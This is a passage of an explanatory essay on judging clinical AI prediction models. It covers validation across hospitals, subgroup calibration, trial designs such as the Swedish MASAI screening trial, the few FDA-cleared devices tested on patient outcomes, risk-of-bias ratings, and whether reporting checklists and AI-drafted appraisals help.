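In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster and colleagues argue that one good external result does not make a model "validated". Patients and measurements vary between places and change over time, so a model's performance will vary too. For example, a team that had tested Epic's second version only at MetroHealth would have reported 0.92, without knowing that the result at Michigan would be 0.82. Van Calster and colleagues want researchers to spend less effort on new models and more on testing promising ones in many places, monitoring them and updating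 them.

These positions are easier to reconcile if the evidence required depends on what a paper claims. A paper that claims only to have built a promising model for one hospital can reasonably report just a sound internal validation, preferably with a test on later patients. One that recommends its model to other hospitals needs evidence from several of them. Even then, each hospital should check the model on its own patients before using it, as Wong and colleagues recommend.

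The reviewer could accept the invented manuscript without outside data if the authors test the network on the hospital's more recent admissions and remove any suggestion that other hospitals should use it.

### Performance in patient subgroups

A model can also work differently for different patients in the same hospital. Tuttle and colleagues report results by age for the second version of Epic's model, using one alert threshold for everyone.

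| Age | Had sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |

The AUROC is highest in the youngest group, yet the model missed nearly two-thirds of the sepsis cases in that group (only 54 in total). In the oldest group it caught more cases but flagged about a third of the patients without sepsis. A reviewer should ask for sensitivity and specificity in each group as well as the AUROC.

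Differences by race were smaller, with AUROCs of 0.84 for White patients and 0.89 for Black patients. Wong and colleagues found that performance varied mostly with how common sepsis was in each group, with no further sign of bias by age, sex, race or ethnicity. But they counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so the audit could not show whether doctors had missed sepsis more often in one group.

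Calibration needs the same check. Suppose the invented manuscript's network predicts 40 deaths in the test set and 40 patients die. It predicts 20 deaths among 500 admissions of women, where 28 occur, and 20 deaths among 500 admissions of men, where 12 occur. Overall calibration looks perfect, although the predicted risks are too low for women and too high for men.

The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 1.4 for women, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.98 to 2.0. With so few deaths, the excess could still be due to chance. The authors should report such results with their intervals and should not take a wide interval as evidence that the groups are alike.

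### From a correct prediction to a better outcome

An accurate alert helps only if it changes what staff do and the change helps the patient. At the 10% threshold, the invented manuscript's network flags 32 of the 40 test admissions that end in death. Suppose staff, tired of false alarms, respond to only half of these alerts. They would have monitored eight of those 16 patients closely anyway. If close monitoring saves one in four of the other eight, the alerts prevent two deaths per 1,000 admissions.

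The share of patients whom a model usefully identifies can be small. The 2021 test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model included 2,552 patients with sepsis, and the model identified only 183 (7%) whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose the network gives 100 patients a 40% risk of death, and 40 would die with full treatment. If doctors withhold intensive care because of the prediction, perhaps 60 will die. The network's AUROC will probably rise, because more of its high-risk patients have died, even though its predictions contributed to 20 extra deaths. If doctors instead respond with effective treatment and only 20 die, its AUROC will probably fall. A model's performance after it goes into use is therefore hard to interpret on its own.

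Alerts can affect the recorded outcome without affecting anyone's health. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model while staff were seeing its alerts. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders would make the patient more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version, which is somewhat reassuring.

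### Silent tests, before-and-after studies and randomised trials

| Design | What researchers do | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent test | Run the model on current patients but hide the predictions | Accuracy with live data, unaffected by the model's own alerts | No evidence about how staff respond |
| Before-and-after study | Compare outcomes before and after staff start using the model | Whether outcomes changed | Something else may have caused the change |
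| Randomised trial | Assign patients, wards or hospitals at random to use the model or not | Whether the model caused a difference | Cost, and the number of patients needed |

Dutta and colleagues ran silent tests, as did Tuttle and colleagues. These tests can reveal practical faults that don't show up in old records, such as a blood result that reaches the model hours late. Wong and colleagues would have preferred a silent test of both versions, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

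Before-and-after studies are convenient because a hospital has to switch the model on at some point anyway, but they can show an improvement that the model did not cause. Suppose 20 of 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die in the year before alerts begin. The next year, 20 of a similar 100 patients die, but doctors also diagnose 50 milder cases they would previously have recorded as something else, and two of those patients die. The death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis falls from 20% to about 15% (22 of 150), although the model has saved no one. Counting deaths among all admissions avoids this problem, but a mild winter or a new intensive care unit could still explain an improvement.

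Randomisation deals with such explanations by making the groups alike apart from chance differences. If researchers randomise individual patients, doctors who learn from alerts about some patients may treat the others differently. Researchers can randomise whole wards or hospitals instead, but they need more patients to do so. DECIDE-AI covers the reporting of small early studies in live use, and CONSORT-AI covers the reporting of full trials.

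Detecting a small drop in deaths can take a very large trial. If the invented manuscript's network cut the death rate from 4.0% to 3.8%, a trial would need about 147,000 admissions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers therefore often measure something more common than death, such as the time to treatment, and readers then have to judge whether improving it would help patients.

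### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, one of the largest trials of medical AI, randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software chose whether each mammogram needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. Hall (2026) identifies the software as Transpara in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*.

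Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The primary outcome was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Without AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (95% CI 0.65 to 1.18), *p* = 0.41 |
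| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | *p* = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | *p* = 0.88 |

The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. But the researchers designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 18% is just within that margin. This result is useful because AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work.

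The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because sensitivity here is the share of all cancers that screening found. It rises when screening finds more cancers, even if interval cancers stay equally common. The published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If both groups had had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, those detection rates alone would have produced sensitivities of 78% with AI and 74% without.

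Some of the extra cancers might have become dangerous years later, and others might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up, including deaths from breast cancer, would help separate the two. The trial provides strong evidence that this way of using AI can save work without a large rise in missed cancers, but it has not established that women live longer.

### Three of 1,357 devices

Trials like this are rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) searched for evidence on every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. It linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, although its table classes four of those trials as retrospective. Twelve devices had results in the trial registry, 12 had peer-reviewed publications, and three had a trial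 whose main outcome was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

Most of the devices reached the market through a route called 510(k), which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but does not require a new prospective trial. Of the 34 trials, 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome, and 25 had 500 participants or fewer.

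The search could easily have missed trials. The researchers took trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages for 510(k) devices, some of which they could not open in full. A trial that began after clearance might not appear there. The researchers covered only one registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, and did not look systematically for unregistered studies. They also searched the medical literature separately, combining device and company names with terms such as "mortality" and "readmission", so they could have missed papers that used other terms for their outcomes.

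The searches could miss the Swedish trial, for example, even though it is on ClinicalTrials.gov and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as FDA-approved. The search for registered trials would find it only if an FDA summary gave its number, and the literature search might miss a paper about "interval cancer".

Three is therefore a minimum, and "3 found" would be a safer title than "3 actually tested". Some devices only sharpen images or measure an organ, and few people would ask for a survival trial for those. But *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which used other evidence, also found few trials. It examined 691 devices cleared by 2023. Study details were available for 368 of them, and only six of those studies were randomised trials.

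## Whether guidelines and checklists improve studies

Two reviews of older papers provide a baseline for judging whether prediction studies have improved. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, sampled machine-learning papers from 2018 and 2019 across all medical specialties and assessed 171 analyses with the original PROBAST. They rated 148 (87%) at high risk of bias. Of the 152 newly developed models, 56% had too few outcome events for their number of predictors, and researchers had handled missing data poorly in 41%.

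Dhiman and colleagues reported a similar figure, 84%, for cancer models. Of the 37 external validations in the same papers, a smaller share (19, or 51%) were at high risk, but 17 were unclear because the papers left out necessary information, and only one was at low risk.

### Little change since the baseline

Several teams have since used the newer tools. In *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data*, Shahzad, Khan and colleagues (2026) appraised 48 studies on predicting live birth after fertility treatment. They rated 40 as high risk, seven as unclear and one as low risk. In *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026) rated 13 of 18 studies as high risk and none as low risk. In *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties*, Ghimire,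 Chari and colleagues (2026) also found no low-risk study among 1,063.

| Review | Papers | Tool | Rated | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andaur Navarro and colleagues | All specialties, 2018–2019 | PROBAST | 171 analyses | 87% |
| Dhiman and colleagues | Cancer, 2019 | PROBAST | 152 models | 84% |
| Shahzad and colleagues | Live birth, mostly 2024 or later | PROBAST+AI | 48 studies | 83% |
| García-Martínez and colleagues | Suicide risk, up to 2026 | PROBAST+AI | 18 studies | 72% |
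| Ghimire and colleagues | Neurosurgery, 2015–2026 | PROBAST with additions from PROBAST+AI | 1,063 studies | 90% |

These figures show no sign of a large improvement, but they are not comparable enough to rule out a modest one. The reviews cover different diseases, and some teams rated models while others rated whole studies. PROBAST+AI also covers problems that the older tool did not, such as data leakage, so a study of the same quality could now get a worse rating. The 72% comes from so few studies that its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 88%, which includes both baseline figures.

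It is also early to judge the effect of TRIPOD+AI, which appeared in 2024, and PROBAST+AI, which appeared in 2025. Many of these researchers had probably finished their analyses before they could read either. In a fairer test, the same assessors would apply one tool to papers from one field published before and after the guidance came out.

*Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias*, by Langenhuijsen, Janse and colleagues, combined PROBAST ratings from 139 systematic reviews and found that the risk of bias had stayed about the same over time. But across 1,448 models from eight reviews, the average number of participants and outcome events rose considerably between 2015 and 2019 before levelling off, and internal validation became more common.

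### How completely authors report

Average adherence to reporting guidelines varies widely between reviews. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that machine-learning studies met 28% of TRIPOD+AI on average, while conventional studies met 38% of the older TRIPOD. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of research on cancer patients, put average adherence to TRIPOD+AI at 60%.

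The result depends heavily on how reviewers score partly reported items, so it doesn't show that one group of researchers reports twice as well as the other. For example, the invented manuscript gives an AUROC but no confidence interval. A strict reviewer would give it no credit for that item, and a lenient one might give it full credit.

Completeness scores depend on how partly reported items are counted. In *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) scored one group of 18 health manuscripts as 57% complete when partly reported items counted for nothing, and as 75% complete when those items counted in full. In *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues have now published a standard scoring tool that divides the guideline into 136 elements. The tool should make future scores easier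 to compare, but it cannot correct those already published.

*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, describes a study in which researchers checked abstracts from two 18-month periods against the same four TRIPOD+AI criteria. No abstract met all four. Nearly all named a performance measure, but fewer than one in five gave a confidence interval, and that share did not increase between the two periods. Fewer abstracts in the later period reported the number of participants.

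### Why two assessors disagree

In the live-birth review, the first author rated all 48 studies, and two co-authors then rated them again without seeing the first ratings. Their overall ratings matched the first author's for 59% and 68% of the studies, but Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.09 and 0.11.

Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

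$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of studies on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each handed out the same mix of ratings at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Suppose two assessors each rate 90 of 100 studies high and 10 low. By chance, both would say "high" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the studies and "low" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 82%. If they agree on 84 studies, that is only slightly better than chance. The same 84 agreements would be well above chance if each assessor had rated half of the studies high, because $p_e$ would then be 50%.

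| | Each rates 90 of 100 high | Each rates 50 of 100 high |
|---|---|---|
| Studies on which they agree | 84 | 84 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82 | 50 |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Gwet's AC1 is an alternative that assumes less chance agreement when most studies get the same rating. In the live-birth review it was 0.47 and 0.62.

Shahzad and colleagues attribute their low kappas to nearly every study getting a high rating. This is only part of the explanation, because the assessors also disagreed often, on 41% and 32% of the studies. The kappas imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 55% and 64%, only slightly less than the assessors achieved.

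The disagreements also changed the results. The co-authors were stricter, and after rereading the disputed papers, the team changed 11 overall ratings, ten of them towards higher risk. Three studies lost their low-risk rating. With a single assessor, the review would therefore have reported several low-risk studies instead of one.

Training seems to help people agree when they rate studies with PROBAST. *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* describes an experiment in which six people rated 20 studies with only the published instructions, then another 22 after training. Agreement on the overall rating, measured by AC1, rose by 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.63). The second set of studies may have been easier to rate, but the gain is large enough that training probably explains much of it. Good agreement is also possible in ordinary reviews.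 In *Risk prediction models for cognitive impairment*, two people assessed 19 studies and reached a kappa of 0.78.

Assessors need shared rules because checklist questions leave room for interpretation. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance*, a study of brain-injury models, counted ten outcome events per predictor as enough, but notes that others now suggest at least 20. A study with 15 would meet only the first threshold.

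Review teams also differ in how they rate retrospective data. In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure*, assessors rated 66% of analyses at high risk of bias in the participants domain because the data were retrospective. Ghimire and colleagues also reviewed mostly retrospective studies, but rated 63% of them at low risk in that domain.

### Whether a high rating predicts a worse model

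A model rated at high risk of bias should perform worse in new patients than first reported. The best evidence that this happens comes from a registry of 556 published models, of which assessors rated 529 at high risk and 20 at low risk. When researchers tested models on new patients, discrimination fell by a median of 11.7% for the high-risk models and 0.9% for the low-risk ones.

The high-risk models varied widely, however. The middle half ranged from a loss of 33.3% to a gain of 2.6%, so some held up well. The rating is informative about models on average but cannot replace external validation of the particular model a hospital wants to use.

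The neurosurgery review seems to be only weak evidence against this. Its pooled AUROC was 0.86 with or without the high-risk studies, and Ghimire and colleagues conclude that the weakest studies do not explain the high figure. But none of the studies was rated low-risk, so all those left after the exclusion were rated unclear. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of what well-conducted studies would find. It also compares published AUROCs from different studies instead of testing the same models on new patients.

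In the live-birth review, high-risk studies had a pooled AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.764 for the others. The difference was not statistically significant by the main method (*p* = 0.17), but it was by another (*p* = 0.009).

Asking whether a study stated its time zero, the point in treatment when a doctor would make the prediction, worked better than using the overall rating. Nine of the 48 studies did not clearly state it. Their models had a pooled AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.715 for models meant for use before treatment. After adjustment for external validation and risk of bias, a missing time zero was associated with an increase equivalent to raising an AUROC from 0.75 to 0.90. Some of these models probably used information from later in the treatment. The analysis is exploratory, but a reviewer can ask about time zero in a minute.

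### Reminders, templates and expert checks

Randomised trials have tested several ways to get authors to report more. The trials described here all concern other kinds of health research, mostly clinical trials, so they are indirect evidence about TRIPOD+AI.

In *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) ran two trials of a low-effort reminder for reviewers. A computer randomly assigned each manuscript sent out for review to the journal's usual process, either alone or with an extra email. The email listed the ten most important and poorly reported guideline items and asked reviewers to check them. Assessors who did not know which group each manuscript was in then scored the published articles.

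| Type of manuscript | Articles scored | Items reported, with reminder | Items reported, without | Difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of clinical trials, seven journals | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Protocols for clinical trials, *BMJ Open* | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

The reminders made little or no difference. There was plenty of room for improvement in the second trial, so a ceiling effect cannot explain the result. Reviewers may have been too busy to do more unpaid work, or may have known the guidelines no better than the authors did. Some may have missed the email, which came separately from the journal's usual instructions.

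Struthers and colleagues tried to reach authors earlier, with a writing template that included the guideline's items. Manuscripts written with the template were 57% complete, compared with 50% for those whose authors got only general advice and the name of the right guideline. Only 37 of the 130 participants sent in a manuscript, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Having an expert check manuscripts did improve reporting. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial of 24 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. For half of them, a researcher who knew the guideline compared the text with eight core items and told the authors, through the editor, exactly what was missing. Revised manuscripts in that group reported 7.0 of the eight items on average, against 5.7 in the other group. The adjusted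 difference was 1.4 items (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.6).

The trial was small, and the team had to estimate scores for six manuscripts that the journal rejected. But Speich and colleagues say that an expert checker clearly improved reporting in two randomised trials, and they urge journals to hire such checkers, as the journal *Trials* has done.

### Endorsing a guideline and enforcing it

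Many journals endorse reporting guidelines, either by recommending them to authors or by asking for a completed checklist. Few enforce them, which would mean having someone check the manuscript against the checklist and hold the paper back until the authors add what is missing.

*BMJ Open* requires a checklist for clinical trials, but Blanco and colleagues noticed that editors sometimes sent manuscripts to reviewers without one. They screened 28 manuscripts that the journal had not immediately rejected, and four had no checklist.

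Suppose the invented manuscript comes with a TRIPOD+AI checklist. For the item on performance with confidence intervals, the checklist cites the page where the 0.91 appears, but that page gives no interval. An editor who only confirms that the form is attached will pass it, so the journal will ask for the interval only if someone checks the page.

All these trials measured only how complete the reports were. A checker at this stage can get an interval added in an afternoon, but the network will still have learned from only 160 deaths. To improve the research itself, funders or ethics committees would have to ask the same questions before a study starts.

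### Objections to checklists

Critics say that checklists turn into box-ticking, and an earlier pilot that Struthers and colleagues describe supports them. Twenty authors completed a checklist just before submitting, and 15 of them added nothing to their methods section. The other five increased the share of items they reported from 63% to 74%. This is a good argument against relying on authors to check their own papers at the last minute, but only weak evidence against checklists, since the expert at *BMJ Open* used one too.

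The workload is a more serious problem. The expert check of eight items took 87 minutes on average. At that rate, checking the 37 main items in the TRIPOD+AI scoring tool would take nearly seven hours. Some editors also fear that reviewers who have to check reporting will comment less on whether a study matters.

There is also a shortage of statistical reviewers, according to Bennett, Leary and colleagues (2026) in *Statistical reviewing for a medical journal*, who cite a survey in which 36 of 107 journal editors rarely or never used one. The practical answer is to give the job to paid staff and keep the checklist short. In one test, a shortened PROBAST identified 96 of 98 high-risk models. It flagged none of the other four models, but four is too few to judge how often it raises false alarms.

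Another complaint is that the appraisal tools are too strict to tell studies apart. In the liver-failure review, assessors rated 1,410 of 1,417 analyses at high risk of bias, which doesn't help a doctor choose between models. The ratings may still be right, because about 90% of those analyses did not report calibration. If nearly every study has a serious flaw, a tool that spread its ratings evenly from low to high risk would be misleading.

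An overall rating does lose detail, though. Suppose a revision of the invented manuscript splits the data by patient and adds a calibration plot, a confidence interval and both comparators. An assessor could still rate it at high risk of bias because the test set has only 40 deaths, giving it the same rating as the original even though it deserves much more trust. Reviews should therefore publish the answers to the individual questions, and readers should look at those before the overall rating.

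The last objection is that assessors mark studies down for missing information. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, reviewed models that predict a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. They used the older PROBAST because they feared that a full assessment with the new tool would be "dominated by underreporting rather than demonstrated bias". The concern is reasonable, since Dhiman and colleagues lacked information for 31% of the questions they asked about cancer models.

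But in both versions of the tool, an answer of "no information" should on its own lead to a rating of "unclear", not "high". Readers should distinguish between those two ratings when they see a headline figure. A journal's reviewer is in a better position than someone appraising a published paper, because the reviewer can ask the authors what they did.

### Appraisals drafted by AI

Reviewers have started to use language models for part of this work. In the live-birth review, the two co-authors read every paper and used Anthropic's Claude to draft and check their ratings. García-Martínez and colleagues used ChatGPT to find the relevant passages and suggest preliminary judgements, which two people reviewed independently.

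Neither team reports how often the AI's draft was wrong, so these reviews show that people find the method convenient but don't establish its accuracy. The 59% and 68% agreement in the live-birth review can't serve as an error rate either, because it compares AI-assisted ratings with a colleague's ratings, which the team later revised. People who see a draft first may also be inclined to accept it, and two assessors who use the same model may repeat the same mistake.

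Simple agreement would be a poor test of such a system. A program that rated every study high without reading it would match the final ratings for 83% of the live-birth studies and 90% of the neurosurgery studies, but its kappa would be 0.

A useful test would compare the AI's answer to each question with the agreed answer of trained people working without it, and would count missed flaws and false alarms separately. Suppose that in 30 of 100 manuscripts, some patients appear in both the training and test sets, and the AI flags 27 of those manuscripts along with 14 of the other 70. It has found 90% of the manuscripts with this flaw, but about a third of its warnings are wrong. An editor could use that system to decide which manuscripts a statistician should read first, but not to reject any.
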